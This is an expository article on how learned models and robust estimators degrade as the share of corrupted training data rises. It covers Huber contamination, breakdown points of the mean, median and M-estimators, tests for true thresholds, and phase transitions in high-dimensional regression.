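# Thresholds in how learned models degrade when their training data is corrupted

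## Corrupted training data and what counts as a threshold

A machine learning model learns its parameters from examples, and in practice some of the examples are wrong. An annotator clicks the wrong category, a sensor sticks at its maximum reading, or someone deliberately adds bad records. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a reported range of 8.0% to 38.5% for wrong labels in real-world datasets, so model builders cannot assume the share is tiny.

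A model trained on 5% bad data may work almost as well as it would have on clean data. Whether 10% or 20% is also safe depends on how the damage grows. If it builds up steadily, a few small trials are enough to estimate the effect of more corruption. But if the model holds up to some level and then fails over a narrow range, a good result at 5% is little help in predicting the result at 20%. Robust statistics, which studies estimates from partly bad data, has proofs of sharp limits for several estimators. It is harder to determine whether deep neural networks trained on wrong labels have limits of the same kind.

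### Who chooses the bad points, and what they know

The corrupted fraction ε is the share of training examples that are wrong or replaced, so a training set of n examples contains about εn bad ones. The same ε can harm a model by very different amounts, depending on how the corruption arises.

Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model is the classic starting point. Each example comes independently from the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ, where P is the good distribution and Q is an arbitrary one. An adversary, the statisticians' term for whatever chooses the bad points, malicious or not, picks Q. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023), this adversary knows P and the learning algorithm but never sees the sample. It can add bad points but cannot remove good ones. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that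 the number of bad points in a sample of n examples is random, with an average of εn.

Strong contamination gives the adversary much more power, because it can look at all n examples before choosing εn of them to replace with anything it likes. An attacker with a copy of the dataset and write access to part of it has roughly this power. An oblivious adversary has intermediate power. It can coordinate its bad points with one another but must choose them before anyone draws the data.

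Canonne and colleagues report that seeing the data hardly helps an adversary when the task is to estimate the mean of a bell-shaped distribution, because the statistician needs the same order of data either way. For the easier task of testing whether the mean is zero, they prove that the adversary who sees the data does strictly more harm over a range of settings. Keeping the training set secret could therefore be a partial defence against poisoning, although they also give evidence that the difference between the adversaries disappears for algorithms that run in reasonable time.

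Adversaries also differ in whether they add, delete or replace points, and *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines a version of each. The type of adversary affects how the corrupted fraction ε is calculated. Replacing 10 examples out of 100 gives ε = 10%. Adding 10 bad examples to 100 clean ones gives 10 out of 110, or 9.1%, even though the poisoning ratio (bad points inserted per clean point) is 10%. The gap between the two numbers grows as more bad points are added, and at a poisoning ratio of 100% the corrupted fraction is 50%.

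Regression, where a model predicts a number y from inputs x, allows a milder kind of corruption. Every input stays correct, and only some of the responses are corrupted, regardless of their inputs. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) distinguishes two versions, in which either the noise added to a response becomes arbitrary, or an arbitrary value replaces the whole response with probability ε. An adversary that can see the inputs is more dangerous, because it can corrupt the responses at unusual inputs, where a few observations determine the fit.

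In classification, the usual corruption is a wrong label. Song and colleagues describe label noise with a transition matrix T, whose entry T<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that an example of true class i is labelled j. Under symmetric noise at rate τ with c classes, the true label survives with probability 1−τ and each of the other classes gets τ/(c−1). Under class-dependent noise, some errors are more likely than others, so a dog is more likely to be labelled "cat" than "fish". The extreme case is pair noise, where all the errors from one class go to a single other class. The spread of the errors determines the noise rate at which a wrong label becomes more common than the true one within a class. Some experimenters instead relabel a share of examples uniformly over all c classes, including the true one, so some of the new labels are correct. With ten classes, randomising 50% of the labels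 makes only 45% of all labels wrong.

All of these matrices give every picture of a dog the same chance of being mislabeled. Real annotators make more mistakes on some pictures than others, such as those of a blurred dog, a dog seen from behind, or a breed that looks like a wolf. Under feature-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the input, so errors concentrate in some regions of the input space. A dataset with 10% wrong labels overall may contain a region where most labels are wrong. Song and colleagues call this model more realistic but less studied because of its complexity.

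Finally, an input can be corrupted while its label stays correct. Vepakomma's *Robustness in train and test time* describes 2018 work by Shafahi and co-workers in which poisoned training images looked normal to people but made a model mistake a fish for a dog. Checking labels by eye would not catch this. Adversarial training also alters the inputs and keeps the labels, but the trainer does this to make the model more robust, and the size of the alteration matters as well as the number of altered examples.

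### Four shapes of a damage curve

Let D(ε) be the damage, the extra error of a model trained with a fraction ε of its data corrupted, compared with the same model trained on clean data. In most theoretical and experimental results, D(ε) has one of four shapes.

In the linear case, D = aε, and every additional bad example degrades the model by the same amount. If 5% corruption lowers accuracy by one point, 20% lowers it by four.

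A power law, D = aε<sup>b</sup>, can curve but has no threshold, because doubling the corruption ε multiplies the damage D by 2<sup>b</sup> at any starting level. With b = 1/2, the first bad points do the most harm, and going from 5% to 20% corruption only doubles the damage. With b = 2, the same increase multiplies the damage by sixteen, and the curve looks flat at first and then steep on a chart with linear axes.

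A typical formula for a steep but smooth curve is D = M/(1 + e<sup>−(ε−ε₀)/w</sup>), where D is the damage at corruption level ε, M the full damage, ε₀ the midpoint and w the width of the change. If ε₀ is 30% and w is 3 percentage points, the damage is negligible at 5% corruption, about 3% of the maximum at 20%, and about 97% at 40%. Such a curve is a concern for anyone deciding how much bad data to tolerate. But if w stays the same as the dataset and model grow, the curve counts as a gradual decline in this subject's terminology, even though it is steep.

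With a true jump, w shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. Only this last shape should be called a threshold, for a reason that comes from physics.

### Why size comes into the definition

Water freezes abruptly because a glass of it holds an enormous number of molecules. Physicists derive a system's measurable properties from a function called the free energy. For a finite number of particles, this function is the logarithm of a finite sum of exponentials, which is smooth everywhere. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) explain in *Statistical physics of inference* that a true phase transition requires a break in this smoothness, so it can occur only in the limit of an infinitely large system. They call any other rapid change a "cross-over".

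The statistical version replaces particles with unknowns and measurements. Both numbers grow at a fixed ratio, and one plots some measure of performance against that ratio or another quantity. A threshold is a value of the plotted quantity at which performance, or its slope, has a discontinuity in the limit. A jump in performance corresponds to a first-order transition in physics, and a kink, where performance stays continuous but its slope jumps, corresponds to a second-order transition.

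A toy example shows how the threshold sharpens as the number of examples grows. Suppose a learner works as long as no more than 30% of its examples are bad, and each example is bad independently with probability ε. With 100 examples, the actual share of bad ones varies around ε by about 4.6 percentage points, so the chance of failure rises from 10% to 90% over a range of ε roughly 12 points wide. With 10,000 examples, the range is 1.2 points wide. *Theoretical analysis of optimization problems* (2008) defines the transition region as the range where the probability of some property is neither close to 0 nor close to 1, and tracks how its width shrinks with size. The width shrinks as n<sup>−1/2</sup> in the toy example and as n<sup>−1/3</sup> for the formation of a large connected cluster in a random graph.

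If an adversary fixes the share of bad points exactly, the band in the toy example disappears, and the learner goes from working to failing in a single step as that share rises, even at n = 100. This is why worst-case quantities such as the breakdown point (the smallest bad fraction that can push an estimate arbitrarily far) can have a step at small sample sizes, though they describe only the worst dataset, not a typical one.

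### Three tests for a claimed threshold

Any smooth S-shaped curve has a midpoint that a curve-fitting program will always find, so finding one is not evidence of a threshold. The most demanding test is to predict the threshold's location from theory beforehand, because the prediction can be wrong. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, did this for regression on data containing wild outliers. They used the geometry of high-dimensional polytopes to compute the critical fraction of outliers as a function of the number of parameters per observation, then compared that curve with the failures in their simulations.

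The next test is whether the change sharpens as size increases. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, criticise machine learning researchers for fitting an S-curve to one training run and declaring a transition. They study grokking, the late and sudden onset of generalisation in a network that has already memorised its training set, but their method also applies to corrupted data. Under this method, a claimed transition can fail any of three checks. The curve must steepen as the task grows. Curves of a statistic for different task sizes must then cross at a common point, and the fluctuations between training runs must keep growing with size, whereas they would level off in a smooth cross-over.

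Bi and colleagues enlarge the task and keep the network fixed, because they argue that changing a network's width or depth swaps one kind of model for another. They concede that a task far beyond the range they tried might shift the bottleneck to the network's limited capacity. A corruption experiment also requires a choice of what to enlarge. It can enlarge the data alone, the network alone, or both together, and a curve may sharpen in one of these experiments but not in another.

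The last test is whether an apparent threshold comes from the way the model is scored. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, asked why some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly as the models get larger. Suppose a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right. If the tokens are independent, the score is about p<sup>L</sup>. The same formula applies when bad training data lowers p, so the score can drop sharply while the model's accuracy on each token declines gradually. For a 20-token answer, as p falls from 99% to 95%, 90% and then 85%, the score falls from 82% to 36%, 12% and then 4%.

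Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. The remedy is to rescore the same outputs with a continuous measure. For a classifier, this can be the probability it gives to the correct label, or the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes.

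Some sudden changes remain even with the remedy. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied both of these measures to two exam-style benchmarks and still found a tipping point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Gu and co-workers in which a transition in the mixing ratio of two training datasets remained visible in the validation loss, a continuous measure. An all-or-nothing score is therefore a reason to re-examine a threshold, but does not refute it by itself. Donoho and Tanner also used such a score, counting a regression as broken when fewer than six digits of its coefficients were right, so the evidence for their threshold has to come from the other two tests.

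Each test image is classified either correctly or incorrectly, but images differ in difficulty, so averaging accuracy over many of them smooths out the individual steps. If most images were equally close to the model's decision boundary, a small shift in the boundary would flip them together. Measured accuracy also depends on the test labels. If a fraction ε of those labels is corrupted, even a perfect model scores only 1−ε, so accuracy falls linearly with ε even when the model itself is unchanged. Clean accuracy, which is measured against correct test labels, avoids this problem.

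### How four corruption levels can make a threshold

Because experiments cost money, a researcher may well train at only 0, 10, 25 and 50% corruption. The table shows two invented models. Model A's accuracy follows 95 − 200ε², a power law with no special corruption level. Model B's accuracy declines slowly and then drops by 32 points between 35% and 40% corruption.

| Corrupted fraction | Tested? | Accuracy of A (%) | Accuracy of B (%) |
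|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | yes | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| 5% | no | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| 10% | yes | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| 15% | no | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| 20% | no | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| 25% | yes | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| 30% | no | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| 35% | no | 70.5 | 80.0 |
| 40% | no | 63.0 | 48.0 |
| 45% | no | 54.5 | 46.0 |
| 50% | yes | 45.0 | 45.0 |

Both models have readings of 95, 93, 82.5 and 45 at the four tested levels. On a bar chart with four evenly spaced bars, either model seems to hold up well and then collapse. Part of that impression comes from the even spacing. The tested levels are 10, 15 and 25 points apart, so each drop would look larger than the one before even if the decline were a straight line.

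With a pass mark of 80%, both models pass at 25% corruption and fail at 50%, so a summary could report "a threshold between 25% and 50%" for each. That happens to be true of B. A's score falls below 80% at about 27% corruption, but its curve is no steeper there than at nearby levels, and a pass mark of 70% would have moved the "threshold" to about 35%.

A small test set can also make the curve look flat at first when accuracy is already falling. With 1,000 test images and accuracy near 95%, sampling error is about 0.7 points, which is more than the half point that A loses at 5% corruption, so the early loss is hard to detect.

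The obvious solution is to test more closely spaced levels around the suspected change, which can change the conclusions of even a careful study. When Bi and colleagues re-examined their transition with larger tasks and more closely spaced settings, its estimated location moved from 0.390 to 0.418 (in the share of all possible examples used for training), and the scatter of the estimates shrank to a third of what it had been. The coarser results had suggested a continuous transition, but the finer ones showed some signs of a jump, and they left the question open.

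## How much bad data an estimate can bear

Statisticians often measure an estimator's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest corrupted fraction that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. Frank Hampel introduced it in his 1968 doctoral thesis to complement his influence function, which gives the rate at which an estimate starts to shift when a trace of contamination enters. Multiplying that rate by the contaminated fraction ε gives a linear approximation of the shift, and Hampel wanted to know how large ε could be before the approximation stopped being useful. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls that the simplest answer was the distance to the nearest "pole", the contamination level at which the error becomes infinite. His rule of thumb is that the approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown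 point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

Hampel's definition applies to whole distributions, which amounts to having unlimited data. In 1983 David Donoho and Peter Huber restated it for a sample of n values. Their adversary has the power of strong contamination and can replace any k values of the sample x. In the form that Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, give, the breakdown point of an estimator T is

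(1/n) × min{k : sup |T(x) − T(y)| = ∞},

where the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over every dataset y that differs from x in at most k places. The corrupted fraction is then ε = k/n. Some statisticians, such as Tyler and Yi (2020), in *Breakdown points of penalized and hybrid M-estimators of covariance*, let the adversary add bad values instead.

### The mean and the median of seven numbers

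The whole numbers from 4 to 10 have a mean and a median of 7. An adversary can raise either estimate most by replacing the smallest values with huge ones. The table uses 1,000 as the huge value.

| Values replaced | Corrupted fraction | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 14% | 149 | 8 |
| 2 | 29% | 291 | 9 |
| 3 | 43% | 433 | 10 |
| 4 | 57% | 575 | 1,000 |

One bad value can move the mean as far as the adversary likes. If the bad value is a million instead of a thousand, the mean rises to about 143,000. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/7 for this sample of seven and 1/n for a sample of n, so it approaches zero as the sample grows.

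With three values replaced, the median cannot go above 10, the largest genuine value. With four replaced, the adversary can set the median to any value. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the general formula ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is 4/7 for the seven numbers and 1/2 for any even n. Some textbooks instead use the largest fraction of bad values that an estimate can withstand, which is 0 for the mean and 3/7 for the median here. The two conventions differ by only one observation.

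*Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) describes the same failure with 20 values from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). When values are moved about 200 units to the right, one at a time, the median is still about zero after nine moves but about 100 after the tenth. The jump comes at the tenth move because of how the median is defined, but its height depends entirely on how far away the adversary puts the bad values.

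### Why the limit is one half

Adding 5 to every observation adds 5 to most estimates of a typical value, a property called translation equivariance. No estimator with this property can have a breakdown point above one half, apart from rounding when the number of observations is odd.

Suppose a dataset has six values, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3. An adversary adds a large number λ to the last three, which produces two identical clusters a distance λ apart, and the genuine cluster can't be identified from the data. Subtracting λ from all six values of this corrupted dataset gives a second one, in which the last three values are back in their original positions and the first three have moved λ to the left. Each corrupted dataset differs from the original in only three values, but their estimates differ by exactly λ because the estimator is equivariant. At least one of the two estimates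 must therefore be λ/2 or more away from the original estimate, and the adversary can make λ as large as they like.

The argument depends on equivariance, and Davies and Gather show how easily the limit disappears without it. If any estimator's output is cut off at −n and n, where n is the sample size, the result can never be infinite, so its breakdown point is 1. The estimator still converges to the right answer on clean data, because the cut-offs move outwards as the sample grows. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (He, 2005) calls such a construction mathematically legitimate but contrary to the spirit of the idea. A cut-off can be sensible, though, if the analyst knows the range of possible values. The limit can also be far below one half for estimates with many parameters, as the next section explains.

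### Damage below the breakdown point

A breakdown point of 50% does not mean that 40% bad data are harmless. For the median of normally distributed data, one can calculate the worst damage at every level. Let Φ(t) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. Under Huber's contamination model, the adversary does most harm by putting all the bad data far out on one side, say the right. Everything below the new median t then comes from the good data, so (1−ε)Φ(t) = 1/2, and the worst bias is

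t = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))).

A maximum-bias curve plots the worst bias against ε. If the adversary replaces values instead of only adding them, it can also delete good values on the left, and the formula becomes Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε). The table gives the worst bias in both cases, in standard deviations of the good data.

| Corrupted fraction | Worst bias, bad data added | Worst bias, good data replaced |
|---|---|---|
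| 5% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 2.33 |
| 50% | infinite | infinite |

At 10% corruption, an adversary who can delete good values as well as add bad ones can shift the median nearly twice as far as one who can only add, although the breakdown point is the same. In both cases, the maximum error rises smoothly with the level of corruption and grows without bound only very close to the breakdown point. Even at 49.9% corruption, added bad data can shift the median by only 2.9 standard deviations. Keeping the error from added data below half a standard deviation would require keeping corruption below about 28%, a level at which the error curve has no special feature.

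The same formula shows that Hampel's rule of thumb is slightly too loose for the median. The first column starts with a slope of 1.25, so the straight-line forecast is 0.16 at 12.5% corruption, where the true value is 0.18. At 25% corruption, the forecast is 0.31 and the true value is 0.43.

An infinite bias also requires bad values infinitely far away. Suppose they all lie exactly one standard deviation to the right of the true centre. At 25% corruption, the mean is then off by only 0.25, while the median, though considered robust, is off by 0.43. The median has the smaller error at this level of corruption only if the bad values are more than about 1.7 standard deviations out. With the bad values at one standard deviation, the median's error stops growing at about 41% corruption and never diverges. The median fails sharply at 50% only when bad values can be arbitrarily large.

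Collecting more data does not remove the bias in the table. Klooster and Nielsen (2025) prove in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* that under one-sided contamination the median stays bounded as long as more than half the data are good, but converges to the wrong value.

### Estimators that limit the pull of each point

The mean and the median are both M-estimators, a family that Huber introduced in 1964. An M-estimator of location is the value θ that minimises Σρ(x<sub>i</sub> − θ), where the loss ρ depends on the distance between θ and each observation. The loss ρ(x) = x² gives the mean and ρ(x) = |x| gives the median. At the minimum, Σψ(x<sub>i</sub> − θ) = 0, where ψ = ρ′ is the derivative of the loss and measures how strongly an observation pulls the estimate towards itself. With squared loss the pull grows with distance, so one remote value can outweigh all the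 others, whereas with absolute loss every observation pulls equally hard.

The Huber loss is a compromise between the mean and the median. For a point that differs from the estimate by x, the loss is x²/2 when |x| is at most c and c(|x| − c/2) when it is larger. A point's pull on the estimate therefore grows with distance up to c, as it does for the mean, and stays constant at c beyond that. Usually c is set to 1.345 standard deviations, which makes the estimate about as precise on clean normal data as a mean of 95% as many observations.

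Because each value's pull is at most c, m bad values out of n pull with a total force of at most mc. Once the estimate has moved far enough, the good values pull back with (n−m)c, so the bad values can drag it arbitrarily far only if they make up at least half the sample. Huber proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (1984) that the breakdown point is 1/2 whenever ρ is symmetric and the pull is bounded and never decreases with distance.

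Tukey's loss goes further and gives remote points no pull at all. It levels off at a maximum, usually 4.685 standard deviations out, and points beyond that distance have no effect on the position of the minimum. Statisticians call estimators that use such a loss redescending, because a point's pull rises with distance and then falls back to zero. These estimators can still break down before half the data are bad.

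The reason is that an estimator that disregards remote points can end up disregarding the good ones. Scale the loss so that its maximum is 1, and add m bad values to n good ones, all at the same remote spot. If θ stays with the good data, the good values cost some total A, because they are spread out, and each bad value costs 1, so the total is A + m. If θ moves to the bad cluster, the bad values cost nothing and each good value costs 1, for a total of n. The estimate therefore moves to the cluster once m reaches n − A. As a share of the whole sample, that is Huber's formula

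ε* = (1 − A/n)/(2 − A/n).

For Tukey's loss with the usual setting and normal data, A/n is about 0.12, which puts the breakdown point at about 47%. If the good data were spread out enough to raise A/n to 0.5, the breakdown point would fall to 33%.

Tyler (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, shows how much a redescending estimator, which ignores values beyond a cut-off distance, depends on that distance. He simulated a sample with 80% standard normal values and 20% in a tight cluster around 5. With a small cut-off, the estimate settles on the cluster and would follow it however far it moved. With a larger one, the estimate stays near the majority. With a very large one, it is almost the sample mean, but even a 45% cluster could not move it arbitrarily far, because the cluster would eventually pass the cut-off and stop affecting it. Tyler also notes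 that only a compact cluster can break a redescending estimator. If the bad values are more scattered than the good ones, the estimate survives even when most of the values are bad.

Redescending estimators break down earlier, but they can be more accurate before that point. Klooster and Nielsen prove that Tukey's estimator converges to the correct value, as though the analyst had known which points to discard, if the bad values lie far enough out and their share is below the limit in Huber's formula. When the bad values form a remote, compact cluster, the estimator's damage curve is close to a true jump. Its error is unlimited above about 47% bad data, but below that share it has no lasting error, whereas the median does.

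All of these settings assume that the analyst knows the standard deviation of the good data. Usually the analyst has to estimate it from the same sample, and estimates of spread also have breakdown points. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data, breaks down at 25%. The median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median, normally breaks down at about 50%, but Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven values in which it fails after a single change. Five of the eleven values are 1.3. Changing one more to 1.3 makes them a majority, and the estimated spread falls to zero, which counts as breakdown because analysts often divide by it. Such ties are common in rounded measurements.

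### How much bad data causes a stated amount of harm

One objection to the breakdown point is that it is too pessimistic, since real errors are seldom the worst possible ones. One writer agrees that it is conservative by definition and sees no harm in that, but thinks there is usually no good reason to choose the estimator with the highest breakdown point. Another objection is that it is too lenient, because a bias of three standard deviations does not count as breakdown. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion" that has nothing to do with the distribution of the data.

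In 2005, Davies and Gather resisted the obvious remedy of replacing infinity with a finite amount of harm, because the definition of breakdown would lose its simplicity. They compared breakdown to a derivative, which is also defined by a limit but is useful because it approximates what happens over small finite steps.

In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) define the threshold breakdown point BP<sub>η</sub> as the smallest fraction of a sample that an adversary must replace to move the estimate by at least η, where the user chooses η. For the median of the seven numbers above, it is 1/7 for η = 1, 2/7 for η = 2 and 3/7 for η = 3. For any larger η it is 4/7, the classical breakdown point. For the mean it is 1/7 for every η. Conversely, their m-sensitivity is the largest shift that replacing m values can cause. Plotted against m/n, it is a maximum-bias curve for one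 dataset.

For M-estimators whose pull never decreases with distance, one can calculate both quantities directly. To push the estimate up, the adversary deletes the m smallest values and puts m values at infinity. The estimate moves up by at least η if the remaining good values, measured from the new position, cannot outweigh the bad ones:

Σ<sub>i>m</sub> ψ(x<sub>(i)</sub> − θ̂ − η) + mψ(∞) ≥ 0,

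where x<sub>(i)</sub> is the i-th smallest value and θ̂ the original estimate. A mirror-image condition covers downward shifts, and the smaller of the two values of m gives the answer.

Their data example shows how far the two kinds of breakdown point can differ. In a trial of calcium as a treatment for blood pressure, ten African-American men took calcium and eleven took a placebo. Ke and Avella Medina compared the groups with robust estimates, including one based on the Huber loss, and found no significant effect in the original data. With the Huber loss, changing one man's reading, a tenth of the smaller group, is enough to make the result significant at the 5% level. It is not enough at the much stricter 0.1% level, even after allowing for sampling error. Complete breakdown requires changing half of the smaller group, so an analyst who looked only at the classical breakdown point would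 have missed how fragile the 5% result was.

The new measure accounts for moderate harm but remains pessimistic in large part, because it still assumes an adversary who sees the data and picks the worst replacements. Despite its name, it also does not identify a threshold where bias changes sharply. Ke and Avella Medina prove that, for a broad class of M-estimators that limit the pull of each data point, the large-sample maximum-bias curve is smooth and strictly increasing below 50%. The user chooses η, like a pass mark for accuracy, and any choice corresponds to some point on the curve. More data locate that point more precisely, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n, but do not make the curve steeper there.

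### Why classifiers need a different definition

A classifier's error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the distance in the breakdown formula never becomes infinite. On a literal reading, then, no classifier breaks down, even if it gets every image wrong.

The same difficulty arises with other bounded quantities. Davies and Gather tested Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently two variables rise together and lies between −1 and 1. They took 20 points with a correlation of −0.33 and moved them one at a time towards a rising curve. The correlation was 0.28 after three moves, 0.88 after nine and 1 after fourteen. Some statisticians count a value of 1 as breakdown. Davies and Gather object that each dataset differed only slightly from the one before, and that each correlation was reasonable for its data. They also show that one can redefine distance to be infinite at any value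 one calls a failure, which creates a formal breakdown point even if the damage has grown steadily.

He suggests that a classifier has broken down when it does no better than random guessing, which means 50% error with two equally common classes and 90% with ten. This definition is workable, but like the choice of η, it fixes an amount of harm and leaves open whether the damage curve is steep there. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, define a "breakdown number" as the number of outliers a dataset can contain before an estimator's guaranteed accuracy gets worse. For their own method of estimating d parameters from data with noise variance σ², this number is of the order of σ²d. Beyond it, the guaranteed error grows in proportion to the share of outliers, so breakdown in this sense is the start of a gradual decline.

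Each example can add at most one classification error, and this limit can help the learner. Suppose a fraction ε of N training examples is arbitrary, and the learner picks the classifier with the fewest training errors from some fixed set. Each bad example can give a worse classifier an advantage of at most one error, so the learner's choice makes at most εN more mistakes on the good examples than the best classifier in the set. At 10% corruption, these extra mistakes affect at most about 11% of the good examples, even if an adversary chose the bad ones.

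Real training lacks this guarantee. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, so practitioners minimise a substitute such as the logistic loss. Lecué and Lerasle point out that such losses have no upper limit, which makes the result much more sensitive to outliers. The guarantee also covers only the training examples. A network flexible enough to fit every label, including the wrong ones, correctly classifies all the good training examples at any level of corruption, so the damage appears only on new inputs.

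## Critical contamination levels when there are many parameters

The mean and the median each estimate one number from the whole sample, while a regression with 250 inputs and 500 observations estimates 250 coefficients with only two observations for each. Outliers do more damage when there are so few observations per coefficient, but for some methods theory gives the exact share of outliers at which the method fails.

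### Data and parameters that grow together

Classical statistics keeps the number of parameters p fixed while the number of observations n grows, so the number of observations per parameter grows without limit. In lectures in 1972, Huber listed several alternatives in which p also grows. Later theorists concentrated on the proportional limit, in which n and p both grow but the ratio m = n/p stays fixed. Practitioners already thought in terms of this ratio, and Huber cited crystallographers' advice to keep it above 5.

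In this limit, the number of coefficients p grows with the dataset, so more data does not make the estimates exact. The average squared error over all p coefficients still becomes predictable, because the well-estimated and badly estimated ones balance out. This error depends only on m and the corrupted fraction ε. If it jumps or becomes infinite at some ε, the problem has a threshold in the strict sense.

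### Where least absolute deviations fails

Least absolute deviations is the regression version of the median. It chooses the coefficients b that minimise Σ|y<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>·b|, where y<sub>i</sub> is the response and x<sub>i</sub> the list of inputs. If most readings of a quantity are exactly 7, their median is exactly 7, whatever the others are. Least absolute deviations can likewise recover many coefficients exactly from data that contain outliers but no ordinary noise.

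Donoho and Tanner tested the regression by adding very large errors to k of the n responses, chosen at random, and checking whether it still returned the right coefficients. Their inputs were columns of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose columns are perpendicular to one another, so no observation had unusual inputs. Over many combinations of k, n and p, the results changed abruptly from success to failure along a curve. A few outliers ruined the fit when there were barely more observations than parameters, but with many observations per parameter, the regression returned the right coefficients even when a large majority of the responses were corrupted.

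The predicted curve comes from removing the coefficients from the problem. The data are y = Xβ + W, where the rows of X are the inputs, β holds the true coefficients and W holds the errors, most of which are zero. Multiplying by a matrix A with n − p rows for which AX = 0 gives Ay = AW, which is n − p equations for n unknown errors. Least absolute deviations is equivalent to choosing the solution of these equations with the smallest sum of absolute values.

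Whether that list is the true one is a question of geometry. The lists whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a cross-polytope, the n-dimensional version of an octahedron, and every pattern of outlier positions and signs corresponds to one of its faces. The matrix A flattens this shape from n dimensions to n − p. If a face is still on the surface afterwards, the regression recovers the corresponding pattern of outliers. If the face ends up inside, the regression fails. For a matrix A of independent normal entries, the share of surviving faces tends to 1 below a critical number of outliers per equation, ρ, and to 0 above it. The critical corrupted fraction is then

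ε* = (1 − p/n) × ρ(1 − p/n),

where ρ depends on the number of equations per unknown, 1 − p/n. With two observations per parameter, ρ is about 0.386 and ε* about 19.3%.

Donoho and Tanner then solved 2,948,000 problems of the form Ay = AW to see how size and the type of matrix affect the result. For normal matrices, the width of the transition shrank from about 0.047 outliers per equation with 200 unknowns to about 0.016 with 1,600, in line with the n<sup>−1/2</sup> rule. They also tried eight other kinds of matrix, including Hadamard matrices and some that were mostly zeros. The points of 50% success nearly coincided for all nine kinds. Statistical tests detected small differences from the normal case, but these shrank as the problems grew. Nobody had a theory for this agreement at the time, and it has exceptions, such as a matrix of all ones, which has no useful threshold.

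### The information left for each parameter

Real responses also contain ordinary noise, which rules out exact recovery. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (Donoho and Montanari, 2015) analyzes how large the estimation error gets in regression with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear beyond a cut-off c. The inputs are clean and normally distributed. The noise in each response follows Huber's contamination model, with a standard normal as the good distribution. The adversary picks the bad distribution, and the analyst picks the cut-off that minimizes the worst-case variance.

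Their answer uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely one observation can locate an unknown value and equals 1 for standard normal errors. Let I(F*) be the least information that an adversary can leave at contamination level ε. It falls to about 0.80 at 5% contamination and 0.67 at 10%. To calculate it from Huber's 1964 equations, one solves 2φ(c)/c − 2Φ(−c) = ε/(1−ε) for c and then computes I(F*) = (1−ε)(2Φ(c) − 1), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the share of that distribution below x.

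When p is fixed and n is large, the worst-case variance of the best-tuned estimator, multiplied by n so that it does not shrink to zero, is 1/I(F*). In the proportional limit, Donoho and Montanari prove that it is

V = 1/(I(F*) − 1/m)

as long as m × I(F*) is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Since I(F*) is the information per observation and m the number of observations per parameter, the estimator breaks down when the information per parameter falls to 1.

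The extra term 1/m comes from feedback between the coefficients. While the regression estimates one coefficient, the errors in all the others act as additional noise in the responses. Let τ² be the variance of this additional noise, and let v = 1/I(F*). In the worst case, noise of total variance 1 + τ² produces estimation errors that act as additional noise of variance (1 + τ²)v/m in the next round. Starting from τ² = 0, the successive values of τ² are v/m, then v/m + (v/m)², and so on. If v is smaller than m, these values converge to (v/m)/(1 − v/m), and multiplying by m gives the formula for V. If v is at least m, each round adds at least as much noise as the one before, and τ² grows without limit.

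With m = 2, the worst-case variance is 3.38 at 5% contamination. Donoho and Montanari give a variance of 136.4 at 18.75% and put the breakdown at 19.24%. Solving Huber's equations directly gives about 118 and 19.28% instead. The values differ because a tiny numerical error in I(F*) changes the variance a lot this close to the breakdown.

Another simulation used 500 observations and 250 parameters, with the outlying errors at equal distances on both sides of zero. The table shows the standard error of the coefficients.

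| Position of outlying errors | Standard error at ε = 5% | Standard error at ε = 18.75% |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 1.59 | 1.99 |
| ±5 | 1.87 | 3.51 |
| ±10 | 1.88 | 5.56 |
| ±20 | 1.86 | 8.73 |
| ±100 | 1.84 | 37.88 |

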